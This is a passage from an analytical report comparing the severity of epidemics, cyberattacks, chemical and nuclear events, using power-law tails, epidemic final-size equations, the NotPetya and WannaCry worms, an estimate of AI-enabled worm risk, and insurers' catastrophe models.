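| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion, large American companies only |
| Jaguar Land Rover attack, 2025 | $2.55 billion, Britain only |

Bhopal was an accident at a pesticide plant in India, and Halabja was an attack by Iraq's air force on a Kurdish town. Attackers without an air force have killed far fewer people with chemical or biological weapons. The 1995 Tokyo sarin attack and the 2001 US anthrax letters together killed fewer than 20 people.

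The CrowdStrike outage was also an accident. Parametrix, a firm that models cyber losses for insurers, estimated that it cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. The estimate leaves out smaller firms and most companies outside the United States, so the full cost was higher.

A cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped the carmaker's production for five weeks from September 1, 2025. Carrier Management (2025) reports that it cost the British economy about £1.9 billion, mostly through lost output at the company and its suppliers, and affected more than 5,000 organisations. According to *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025), the estimate is from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that grades cyber incidents, and the Centre did not expect a full recovery until January 2026. Wells (2025) gives the Centre's modelled range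 as £1.6–2.1 billion.

The Centre put the attack in Category 3 of 5. On the economic scale in Britain's National Risk Register, a cost in the billions is level 4 of 5. The scales measure different things because the Centre also considers how many people an incident affects (Infosecurity Magazine, *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*).

NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, probably cost more than either, at about $10 billion by the usual estimate.

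At the American value of $14.2 million a life, the CrowdStrike loss is equivalent to about 380 deaths, and the Jaguar Land Rover loss to about 180. The exact value hardly matters for COVID-19, whose deaths outweigh the CrowdStrike loss at any value above about $240 a life.

### Why COVID-19 has several death tolls

Governments reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths for 2020–2023. In May 2026, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 22.1 million excess deaths for the same years, as Down To Earth's *COVID-19* (2026) reports. Excess deaths are deaths beyond the number expected in normal times. They include COVID-19 deaths that no test confirmed and deaths that happened because hospitals were full.

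Excess deaths are the better measure of the pandemic's size, but researchers have to estimate them. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022), which reports an earlier WHO estimate, puts the total for 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million, with an uncertainty interval of 13.23–16.58 million. For India alone the interval was 3.31–6.45 million. The researchers had monthly national death counts for only 100 countries, so they used a statistical model for the rest, based on factors such as test results, lockdowns and rates of heart disease.

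Even with good death records, estimates of the pandemic's toll can differ, because nobody can observe how many people would have died without it. Msemburi and colleagues first estimated 195,000 excess deaths in Germany, then lowered the figure to 122,000 after finding that their method had set the expected number of deaths too low.

*Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* separately puts the total for the same two years at about 15.9 million deaths. The agreement is encouraging, though both groups had to fill the same gaps in the world's death records.

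COVID-19's rank among historical epidemics depends on which death count is used. Against the middle estimates in Cirillo and Taleb's list, it would rank fifth with 22.1 million deaths and eighth with 7.0 million. Ranked by the share of the world's population killed at the time of each epidemic, it would be twelfth even with the higher count. The Black Death killed about a third of humanity by their middle estimate, equivalent to 2.7 billion people today.

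### What is a power-law tail?

Epidemics have no typical size. In Cirillo and Taleb's list of 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, the median is 76,000 deaths and the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death alone accounts for almost 40% of all the deaths, and the three largest epidemics together account for almost three-quarters. Some other kinds of harm vary much less. For example, the number of people who die in car crashes in a large country changes little from year to year, and no single crash adds much to the total.

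The standard model for data like these is a power law. The chance that an event reaches at least size *x* is

P(*X* ≥ *x*) = (*u* / *x*)^α

where *u* is the minimum size at which the pattern starts and α is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If α is 0.7, the chance that an event is at least 1,000 times the minimum size is 1,000^−0.7, or about 0.8%. If α is 2, it is one in a million.

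An exponent of 1 or less has a strange consequence, which is that the average does not exist. To see why, sort the possible events into bands, each covering sizes ten times as large as the last. Each band adds to the average according to how likely it is and how large its events are:

| Size, in multiples of the minimum | Chance if α = 0.7 | Added to average | Chance if α = 2 | Added to average |
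|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 80% | 2.3 | 99% | 1.8 |
| 10–100 | 16% | 4.6 | 0.99% | 0.18 |
| 100–1,000 | 3.2% | 9.2 | 0.0099% | 0.018 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 0.64% | 18.4 | 0.000099% | 0.0018 |

With an exponent of 2, each band in the table adds a tenth as much to the average as the one before, and the average settles at twice the minimum size. With an exponent of 0.7, each band is a fifth as likely as the one before but its events are ten times as large, so it adds twice as much. The total then grows without limit as more bands are added, and mathematicians call such an average infinite or undefined.

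In practice the table ends, because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. But the average then depends mostly on where it ends. With an exponent of 0.7, raising the largest possible size tenfold roughly doubles the average.

This is a serious problem for estimating expected harm. The formula Anterola and colleagues use, *N* × *P* × *h*, requires an average harm per successful attack, *h*. If the tail is heavy enough, no number of past attacks will give a stable value for *h*, because the next very large event can outweigh all the earlier ones combined.

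### How heavy is the tail for epidemics?

Cirillo and Taleb modelled the tail of the distribution of epidemic death tolls using the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. Because a death toll cannot exceed the world population, they first transformed the tolls with a formula that stretches values near that limit toward infinity and leaves smaller ones almost unchanged. They then fitted a standard distribution for extreme events to the transformed values and converted the results back to numbers of deaths.

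Their estimate corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.62. Without the population limit, the average would be undefined. With it, they calculate an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. For all 72 epidemics, they calculate an average of 7 million, compared with 4.9 million in the record. Their estimate implies that epidemics so far have killed somewhat fewer people on average than the underlying risk would predict.

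The standard error on Cirillo and Taleb's estimate is large enough that the true exponent could easily be above 1, in which case an average would exist even without the limit. They acknowledge this but argue that the average would still be too erratic to rely on.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal distribution fits them just as well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. Very large events are still fairly common, but the average is finite. Corral drew 72 random values from a log-normal, and they passed Cirillo and Taleb's power-law checks about as well as the real epidemics did. He also found that the power law holds up against the log-normal only for the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths. Even there, the power law's exponent keeps rising as the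 death threshold rises, as it would if the data were log-normal.

Corral is right that 72 epidemics are too few to show which curve is correct. But the log-normal curve he fitted as an alternative still has an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average in the record. More than half of that figure comes from hypothetical epidemics that would kill more people than exist. The choice of curve matters more for mathematics than for planning, because the largest events dominate the average under either one.

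*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar result using a larger dataset of epidemics since 1600. It measures an epidemic's intensity as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration, and finds a tail exponent of 0.71. The paper estimates that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs about once in 400 years on average, which implies a chance of roughly 22% per century. It also estimates that environmental change could raise the yearly chance of extreme epidemics up to threefold in the coming decades, as more diseases pass from animals to people.

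Their exponent isn't directly comparable with Cirillo and Taleb's because they divide by duration. This makes a slow pandemic look mild, even one like HIV/AIDS, which killed about 30 million people over several decades.

The heavy tail in epidemic death tolls may come from exponential growth. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that death tolls can follow a power law even when growth rates vary within a fairly narrow range. An outbreak that doubles 10 times grows about a thousandfold, and one that doubles 20 times grows about a millionfold.

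### How heavy is the tail for cyber losses?

The evidence for a heavy tail in cyber losses is strongest for stolen data. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts or leaks of personal information between 2000 and November 2008, mostly in the United States. They measured each incident by the number of identities involved. Above about 70,000 identities, the sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The distribution had the same shape for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical organisations.

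The largest event in their data was a breach at the retailer TJX that exposed more than 90 million identities. Yahoo later disclosed that a 2013 breach had affected all 3 billion of its accounts, more than 30 times as many. With an exponent of 0.7, about one in 12 breaches at least as large as TJX's should be at least as large as Yahoo's. An analyst who took the largest breach before 2009 as the upper limit would have greatly underestimated how large a breach could be.

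Financial losses may grow more slowly than the number of identities stolen. If a company that loses ten times as many records loses only four times as much money, a tail exponent of 0.7 for identities becomes about 1.16 for money. Because that is above 1, the average financial loss is finite.

Studies of the financial cost of cyber incidents have to rely on losses that companies disclose. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) found 994 cyber losses in a database of companies' operational failures. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) used the same kind of database and separated "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks", since one distribution does not describe both well. The method, set out in *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk* (Eling and Wirfs, 2015), fits a heavy-tailed distribution to losses above a chosen threshold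 and an ordinary one to those below it. Cirillo and Taleb handled epidemics in much the same way.

*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reports a finite expected loss for cyber risk. This matters to insurers, who can't set a premium if the expected loss is infinite. Other researchers have found infinite expected losses, so the question is open. The answer probably depends on the unit, the period and whose losses the data cover.

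Comparing the largest incidents with total losses gives a rougher test. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) examined the 100 largest cyber incidents of the previous five years and found $18 billion in reported losses, or $3.6 billion a year. That is under 1% of the $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for yearly cybercrime, and about 2% of the $200 billion that they attribute to businesses and other organisations. The years differ, and the larger figures include unreported losses, but these differences are too small to explain the contrast with epidemics, where three events caused almost three-quarters of the deaths.

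Most financial losses from cyber incidents so far have come from ordinary incidents. Either cyber losses have a lighter tail than epidemics, or the worst events have not happened yet. About 20 years of data is too little to tell which.

### What the record leaves out

Small, old events are often missing from historical records. Cirillo and Taleb's list contains about as many epidemics that began after 2007 as began in the 1,900 years before 1500. The sixth century surely had many outbreaks that killed 5,000 people, but nobody wrote down the numbers. Maillart and Sornette see the same gap in cyber data, where thefts from home computers are almost entirely missing even though hackers had compromised millions of machines.

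Missing small events barely affects an estimate of the tail, because the researchers fit only the largest events. Errors in the death tolls of those large events matter more. Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by changing every death toll at random by up to 20%, and by dropping up to seven epidemics at a time. The exponent stayed below 1 throughout. But historians' estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza differ by a factor of six. And because Cirillo and Taleb were writing in April 2020, they entered COVID-19 at 133,500 deaths, while the WHO's later figure is about 165 times as large. Correcting that entry raises the average death toll on the list from 4.9 million to about 5.2 million.

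The world has also changed since most of these events. More people live in cities and travel by air, which helps disease spread, but they also have vaccines and antibiotics, so a plague in 1350 is weak evidence about a plague today. Cyber data go out of date much faster. Maillart and Sornette's record, for example, ends before most people had a smartphone.

There are too few events involving chemical or nuclear weapons to fit any curve. The two atomic bombs used in war fell three days apart, and many later weapons are far more powerful. Even the death toll from those two bombs is uncertain by a factor of about two. The lower estimate comes from American work in the 1940s and the higher one from Japanese-led research in the 1970s. Analysts therefore have to model the severity of a nuclear attack today.

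### More attacks, or larger ones?

Nobody has measured whether AI changes the size of the worst cyberattacks. IBM (2026) reports that a quarter of malicious data breaches were AI-enabled, a rise of 56% in a year. It puts their average cost at $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The survey covered 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026). IBM sells security services, and victims may not know whether an attacker used AI. AI may also not be the cause of the higher cost, since attackers who use it may choose richer targets.

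A survey of this size is also likely to miss the most expensive breaches. The Jaguar Land Rover attack cost about 500 times as much as IBM's average breach. If one breach in 10,000 is that expensive, a sample of 602 has about a 6% chance of including one.

In Maillart and Sornette's data, identity thefts became much more frequent until July 2006, but the proportion of large thefts to small ones stayed the same. AI might similarly lead to many more attacks without changing the mix of sizes. Anterola and colleagues assume this when they let AI raise the number of attacks but keep the harm from each one fixed.

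If AI made attacks more common but no more severe on average, the worst attack would probably still get worse, because more attacks mean more chances of an extreme one. How much worse depends on the tail exponent of the loss distribution, which researchers have not agreed on. With an exponent of 0.7, ten times as many attacks would make both the largest loss and the total loss about 27 times as large. With an exponent of 2, the total would rise tenfold and the largest loss about threefold.

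The biological record is a poor guide for a different reason. Almost every epidemic in it was natural, whereas an attacker could choose where to start an outbreak or, as the small death tolls of past attacks suggest, might fail to start one. The worst past pandemics show that a contagious disease can kill tens of millions of people, but they can't be used to estimate how often a deliberate release would come anywhere near that.

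## Does harm that spreads by itself need a different scale?

A contagious disease can harm millions of people even if the attack that started it was small, because each victim can infect others. Some malware spreads from computer to computer in the same way. Poison gas doesn't spread from victim to victim, so it harms only the people it reaches. Deaths and dollars can measure all three, but when harm spreads by itself, its severity depends more on how fast it spreads and how soon somebody stops it than on what the attacker did.

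### From one case to most of a country

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If *R* is 2, one case leads to two more, then four, then eight. Growth slows once many of the people each patient meets have already had the disease.

If nobody responds and nobody is immune at the start, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, *z*, follows from *R* alone:

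*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

Kermack and McKendrick established this final-size equation in 1927, and *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* gives a short derivation. In a population of *N* people, *zN* catch the disease and each passes it on *R* times, making *RzN* transmissions, or *Rz* per person. Some of these reach people who have already had the disease. If transmissions fall at random, a given person receives none with probability e^(−*Rz*). The people who receive none are the fraction 1 − *z* who escape infection, so e^(−*Rz*) = 1 − *z*.

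Because *z* is on both sides, the usual way to solve the equation is to start with a guess and keep putting the answer back in. With *R* at 2 and a first guess of 100%, the results are 86%, 82% and 81%, then settle at about 80%.

| *R* | Share who catch the disease | Immune share that prevents a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | Almost none | None needed |
| 1.2 | 31% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% |
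| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% |

The equation does not include the number of people infected at the start, which has little effect on how large an epidemic becomes. In a country of 67 million, an outbreak with an *R* of 2 eventually infects about 53 million people whether it begins with 10 cases or 1,000. If cases double every three days, the larger start brings the peak forward by about 20 days. A very small outbreak may die out by chance, so the starting number still affects whether there is an epidemic.

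### What immunity and a quick response change

Immunity reduces *R* because some of the people a case would otherwise infect cannot catch the disease. If *R* is 2 and half the population is immune, each case leads to only one more on average, and a large outbreak can't start. In general, the share of the population that must be immune is 1 − 1/*R*, as shown in the last column of the table.

Immunity below the threshold also protects people who are not immune. If 30% of people are immune, *R* falls from 2 to 1.4, and about 51% of the others catch the disease. That is 36% of the whole population instead of 80%, so immunity in 30% of people spares 44% of the population from infection.

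In the model in *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models*, hospital care affects how ill people become but not how many catch the disease. A vaccine given in advance can also change how many people are infected.

The final-size equation also assumes that people don't change their behavior during the epidemic. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* explains why the derivation fails if they become more careful as cases rise. People are then more likely to catch the disease from an early patient than from a later one, so transmissions are no longer spread evenly across patients. The 80% is best read as the result if everyone ignores the epidemic, which is unlikely for a disease that kills many people.

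When there is a response, *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2026) calculates the total by adding the people infected before anyone notices the outbreak to those infected afterward. Suppose that 1,000 people are infectious when health officials find the outbreak, and that isolation and masks bring *R* down to 0.8. Those people infect 800 others, who infect 640, and so on, for about 4,000 further infections. If officials find the same outbreak five doublings later and use equally effective controls, they start with 32,000 infectious people and face about 128,000 further infections.

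An analyst who assigns one severity score to a contagious attack is assuming something about how people will respond. The British planning scenario, in which up to half the population falls ill, corresponds to an *R* of about 1.4 if everyone who catches the disease falls ill and nobody responds. The scenario could equally describe a more contagious disease that people partly control.

### Poison, radiation and war

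Chemical and radiological releases have no reproduction number. A gas gets weaker as it spreads, whereas a person who catches a virus can pass it on at full strength. Harm from a chemical is limited by how much of it there is, where it goes and how many people are there. The Bhopal leak was so deadly because the industrial plant was beside a crowded city, but the people it poisoned did not spread the poisoning to other cities. The amount of radioactive material only falls after a release, though it can travel far on the wind and make land unusable for years.

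Weapons in the same category can differ in whether their harm spreads by itself. Anthrax is a biological weapon, but it rarely passes from person to person, so an anthrax attack is limited in much the same way as a chemical one. A severity figure for "biological attacks" that covers both anthrax and a contagious virus combines events with very different upper limits.

A single nuclear explosion is also limited in this sense, because although it can kill hundreds of thousands of people or more, it does not cause other explosions. The larger danger is that a government responds with its own nuclear weapons. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes different analyses for the two risks. Analysts of nuclear terrorism mostly ask what materials a group could get, and they look at national and local consequences, while analysts of nuclear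 war ask how nuclear-armed opponents would make decisions and look at consequences for whole regions or the world. Neither group has much direct experience to work from.

The effects of a nuclear war could spread far beyond the fighting. Smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to reduce harvests for years. Some climate modellers expect the resulting hunger to kill far more people than the explosions, including many in countries that took no part in the war. Critics doubt that cities would burn so completely, or that enough soot would rise above the rain that washes it out of the air. The number of deaths would also depend on whether countries kept trading food and whether people ate the grain that now goes to animals.

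Even unlikely escalation can account for most of a severity estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one explosion kills 200,000 people and has a 1% chance of starting a war in which 500 million die, mostly of hunger. The expected toll is 200,000 + 1% × 500 million = 5.2 million deaths, 96% of them from the war. At a 0.1% chance, the war still accounts for 71%. The British method scores only the reasonable worst case, so it might exclude the war as a highly unlikely extreme and record 200,000 deaths.

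A nuclear war grows only if people decide to fire more weapons, unlike a virus, which spreads unless people act to stop it. Because escalation depends on these decisions, leaders have a chance to stop at every step, but no equation like the one for epidemics can predict the war's final size.

### The worm that left Ukraine

The closest digital parallel to a contagious disease is a worm, malware that copies itself from computer to computer without the attacker breaking into each one. NotPetya, the most expensive known example, struck Ukraine in June 2017 and permanently scrambled data on the machines it reached. Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers were infected too, as Fortune (2018) reported.

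The attackers seem to have designed NotPetya to do most of its damage in Ukraine, but it also spread to companies with offices or suppliers there. The shipping company Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*, the attack disrupted loading and unloading at 76 of its ports. Maersk put its losses at $200–300 million. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*, the drug company Merck had to stop production and borrow HPV vaccines from an American emergency stockpile. Its losses eventually reached about $870 million.

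The usual total of $10 billion has slightly better support than most figures for cyber damage. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, found only one academic study that explained its method. In it, Crosignani and colleagues added up the losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine and got $1.8 billion. They then compared those companies' customers and suppliers, which the worm had not infected, with similar unaffected firms. They estimated that the customers and suppliers lost a further $7.3 billion in revenue, about four times the infected companies' losses.

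The $9.1 billion estimate could be too high, because some of the missing sales probably went to rivals or happened later. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, although three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti make a cruder calculation from a Ukrainian minister's claim about the national cost. It gives only about $2.6 billion worldwide, but they trust the larger figure more.

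### How bad could a worm be?

WannaCry, which spread a month before NotPetya, shows how quickly a worm can spread. It infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, doubling roughly every 1.2 hours, until a researcher found an off switch in its code. At that speed a worm doubles 20 times in a day, while a disease that doubles every three days takes two months to double as many times.

If the worm had had no off switch and no one had installed the available security update, it would have infected all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers in 13 more hours at the same rate. At a constant cost per computer, the damage would have been nearly $4 trillion. Halstead and Righetti reject this figure for two reasons. The worm would have slowed once it had infected a third to a half of the vulnerable computers, because more and more of the machines it reached would already have had it, and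 people would have had time to disconnect the rest. The cost per computer would also have fallen. A company may have to close when 10% of its computers are down, so losing the other 90% adds much less damage.

Their other methods gave $25 billion for replacing destroyed computers, $408 billion for a version of NotPetya that hurt every economy as much as the real one hurt Ukraine's, and $85–193 billion in scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's. They settle on about $100 billion for the worst versions of the two 2017 worms. They use about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today, because modern defences are better. That limit is far above the $1 billion threshold in the state laws and just short of the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition.

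Halstead and Righetti then estimate how much AI could add. They assume it enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to find and exploit the rare kind of software flaw that lets a worm spread without a user's mistake. They also assume that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards. Their risk model multiplies each type of attacker's ability to launch a destructive worm, their willingness to do so, and the damage it would do. It counts only economic damage.

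On these assumptions, AI adds roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. That is much less than the $67.9 billion Anterola and colleagues estimate for cybercrime as a whole. But a single worm could do more than $1 billion of damage, which no single fraud among those behind most of the $67.9 billion could do.

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The table gives the median answers for 2026.

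| Question | Group | No further AI progress | With the AI ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that costs $10 billion or more | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The respondents' dollar estimates look too high. Two destructive worms have caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009, which averages less than $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti themselves find the starting figures implausible. The estimated increases, about two to five times, are more informative than the totals, but each round of the survey had only 17–21 respondents.

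The respondents also answered before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and most did not expect AI to reach the assumed level of ability until around 2030. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that an unprotected, freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would reach that level. They conclude that companies should test for this ability and consider safeguards if it appears. Respondents disagreed about how much safeguards would help, and some doubted that giving defenders a four-month head start would be enough.

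### Patches, vaccines and backups

A patch, which is an update that fixes a security flaw, protects a computer much as a vaccine protects a person. A software company can copy a patch to every customer at almost no cost, whereas each dose of vaccine has to be manufactured and injected. But patches help only if people install them. Both 2017 worms exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for one to two months. In data from 2008–2014, half of users took about 100 days to install an update. Halstead and Righetti think that, for widely used software, 90% now do so within two weeks to three months, which is much faster but still far too slow against a new worm.

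Computer worms differ from epidemics in that some of the damage they do can be reversed, while deaths are permanent. A company can restore a wiped computer from a backup or buy another, and some customers who couldn't order this week will order next week. But a worm can destroy all of a company's backups at once if it can reach them through the same network. Maersk recovered partly because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one server, which kept the company's only surviving copy of essential data.

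Each extra infection also does less harm as a worm spreads and whole companies stop working, but it can do more harm as an epidemic grows, because patients who would normally survive may die when hospitals are full. Multiplying the harm from a small outbreak by 1,000 may therefore overstate the harm from a worm and understate the harm from an epidemic.

### A separate class for unbounded harm?

Contagious harm differs from other harm in kind as well as size because it has a threshold. If 1,000 people in a country of 67 million catch a disease with an *R* of 0.95, about 20,000 will have had it by the time it dies out. With an *R* of 1.05, the total is about 6 million. *Dependence Structure and Epidemic Outcomes in Heterogeneous SIR Models* (2026) proves that the threshold remains at 1 even when people differ in how many contacts they have and how easily they catch the disease. Chemical releases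 have no such threshold, and slightly more gas generally does slightly more harm.

This is one reason to put self-spreading harm in a class of its own. Another is that calculating expected harm lets many ordinary years offset a very bad one. That works for losses from which a society recovers, but not for a disaster that might leave no functioning society. A separate class would also keep such a disaster from being grouped with smaller ones in an open-ended top tier.

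One argument against a special class for self-spreading harm is that no harm is unbounded, since there are only so many people and computers, and that a list of probabilities for each size of disaster already includes the worst ones. For example, in Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that worms would cost between $100 million and $1 billion in 2026 without further AI progress, and a 0.095% chance that they would cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If we take a middle value for each range, the first adds about $60 million to the expected damage and the second about $3 billion, so the extreme case already gets almost 50 times as much weight without a special class.

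But almost all of that weight depends on the 0.095%, which is a guess. If the median expert had said 0.01%, the contribution would have been about $300 million. Few people can tell those two probabilities apart, yet when the tail is heavy, the answer depends on which one is used. The arithmetic in the reply is correct, but the reply offers little help in estimating the inputs.

A separate class wouldn't supply those numbers either, and whether a virus belonged in it would depend partly on a country's health service. The same virus might have an *R* of 1.5 in one country and 0.8 in another that finds and isolates cases quickly. It seems better to keep one scale and publish three further facts beside each score: whether the harm spreads by itself, how fast it doubles, and how soon the analyst assumes someone will bring it under control.

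## What do insurers' catastrophe models add?

A catastrophe model estimates the chance of a loss of each size, from frequent small disasters to very rare enormous ones. Insurers have long used these models for hurricanes and earthquakes, and now use them for pandemics and cyberattacks. In scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, a pandemic costs the world economy about four times as much as a cyberattack on payment systems. But those scenarios measure lost output and leave out deaths, which make up most of a pandemic's harm at any value that governments officially place on a life.

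### From simulated events to a curve

Because there are so few past disasters to work from, modellers simulate many more. A typical model has four steps:

1. Simulate thousands of possible events and estimate how often each would happen.
2. List what each event could hit, such as people, buildings or companies.
3. Estimate the damage.
4. Add up the loss from each event and rank the events by size.

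The modelling firm AIR Worldwide simulates outbreaks that start anywhere in the world and estimates their impact on 24,000 municipalities, according to Verisk's *World Bank Selects AIR to Model the Innovative Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*.

The result is an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly probability of a loss at least as large as each amount. Four invented events are enough to make a simple one:

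| Event | Yearly chance | Loss | Chance of a loss at least this large | Yearly chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | $500 billion | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | $0.5 billion |
| B | 0.4% | $200 billion | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 | $0.8 billion |
| C | 1.5% | $50 billion | 2%, or 1 in 50 | $0.75 billion |
| D | 8% | $10 billion | 10%, or 1 in 10 | $0.8 billion |

The fourth column gives the curve. Each figure is the event's chance plus the chances of all larger events, assuming at most one happens in a year. The last column adds up to $2.85 billion, the average annual loss, which is the insurers' name for expected harm per year.

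The 1-in-200-year loss is the amount that losses have a 0.5% chance of reaching in any one year. Here it is $200 billion. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year that bad. Over 50 years, there is a 22% chance of at least one such year.

Neither the 1-in-200-year loss nor the average annual loss is enough alone. If event A cost $5 trillion instead of $500 billion, the 1-in-200-year loss would still be $200 billion, but the average annual loss would rise to $7.35 billion. The average annual loss would double whether AI made every event twice as frequent or twice as costly, but the curve would distinguish the two. A $200 billion loss would happen once in 100 years instead of once in 200 if events were twice as frequent, while the 1-in-200-year loss would be $400 billion if they were twice as costly.

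### A pandemic curve measured in deaths

In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues use simulated epidemics to build a curve for deaths. They estimate an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics and 26,000 from diseases such as Ebola. They put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year, or once in 33–50 years.

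Most of the 2.5 million average yearly deaths must come from pandemics worse than COVID-19. If COVID-19 killed 22.1 million people, as the WHO estimates, a 2–3% yearly chance of a pandemic that size adds only about 440,000–660,000 deaths to the average. Smaller pandemics could account for the rest only if they were far more common than they have been. The average therefore depends heavily on simulated disasters with few or no precedents. Cirillo and Taleb had the same difficulty when they fitted a curve to historical epidemics.

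Like the historical record, the curve is a poor guide to deliberate attacks. Madhav and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound and leave out bioterrorism and laboratory accidents. Including those would require modelling what terrorists want and how people in laboratories behave.

### A pandemic and a cyberattack in the same model

Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have modelled several global disasters by the same method, estimating the economic output the world would lose over five years at three levels of severity. The disasters include a cyberattack on a major payments system (Lloyd's, 2023) and a pandemic (Lloyd's, 2024).

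| | Payments cyberattack | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Least severe level | $2.2 trillion | $7.3 trillion |
| Most severe level | $16 trillion | $41.7 trillion |
| Average, weighted by probability | $3.5 trillion | $13.6 trillion |
| Chance that any of the three happens | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Expected loss | $140 billion | $396 billion |

The pandemic is about 3.9 times as severe as the cyberattack on average, but its expected loss is only 2.8 times as large because it is less likely. The 2.9% is the expected loss divided by the average loss.

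Scenarios can rank differently by severity than by expected loss. In a third scenario from the same model, Lloyd's estimates that extreme weather leading to food and water shortages would cost $5 trillion, much less than the pandemic. But its expected loss is $711 billion, much more than the pandemic's, because the model assigns it a far higher probability.

Lloyd's doesn't make clear what period its probabilities cover. It gives the least severe cyberattack a 3.32% chance of happening in the next five years, and also calls it a 1-in-30-year event. These match only if 3.32% is the annual chance, because 3.32% over five years is about once in 150 years. The Lloyd's *Research methodology* repeats the five-year definition but calls the expected loss an "average annual loss". The cyberattack's expected loss could therefore be $140 billion a year if the probabilities are annual, or $28 billion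 a year if they cover five years. The comparison between the two disasters is still valid if Lloyd's used the same period for both, but neither figure can be reliably compared with the $67.9 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues estimate for AI-assisted cybercrime.

The cyber and pandemic scenarios assume different recovery times. In Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost*, the economy recovers fully from the cyberattack by the third year. In Lloyd's *The economic impact*, the mildest outbreak depresses output for two years, a COVID-like pandemic depresses it for about five, and after the worst pandemic the economy struggles to recover within five years.

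Both low-end figures look too high. Lloyd's *Human pandemic* compares its mildest level, a local outbreak, to SARS and MERS, but puts the loss at $7.3 trillion. Economists usually put the cost of the 2003 SARS outbreak at tens of billions of dollars. The mildest cyberattack costs about 15 times the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti suggest as a rough upper limit for a computer worm. An attack on payments could do more damage than a worm, but Lloyd's points out that payment companies mostly run their own separate software, so an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to spread through the whole system. Lloyd's also acknowledges that it has few precedents for estimating cost or frequency.

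### Twenty million deaths and a financial crisis

Lost economic output is a poor measure of a pandemic's severity. In a stress test by the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (2020), a new influenza virus kills 19–25 million people and costs the world $7–17 trillion in output over five years. The Centre calls that loss almost as severe as the financial crisis of 2007–2012, so a scale that counts only output would rank the pandemic slightly below the financial crisis, despite the deaths.

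Adding even a low value for each death would reverse that ranking. Lost output in the stress test is between $280,000 and $900,000 per death, a small fraction of the American value of $14.2 million.

The same problem affects the expected loss in the Lloyd's pandemic scenario. Spread over five years, $396 billion is about $79 billion a year. Madhav and colleagues expect 2.5 million deaths a year, so the deaths outweigh the lost output if each death is valued at more than about $32,000. If the $396 billion is already a yearly figure, the break-even value is about $158,000. The comparison is rough because the two models simulate different events, but official values of a life are so much higher that using better-matched events would be unlikely to change the result.

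### The part of cyber losses that insurers see

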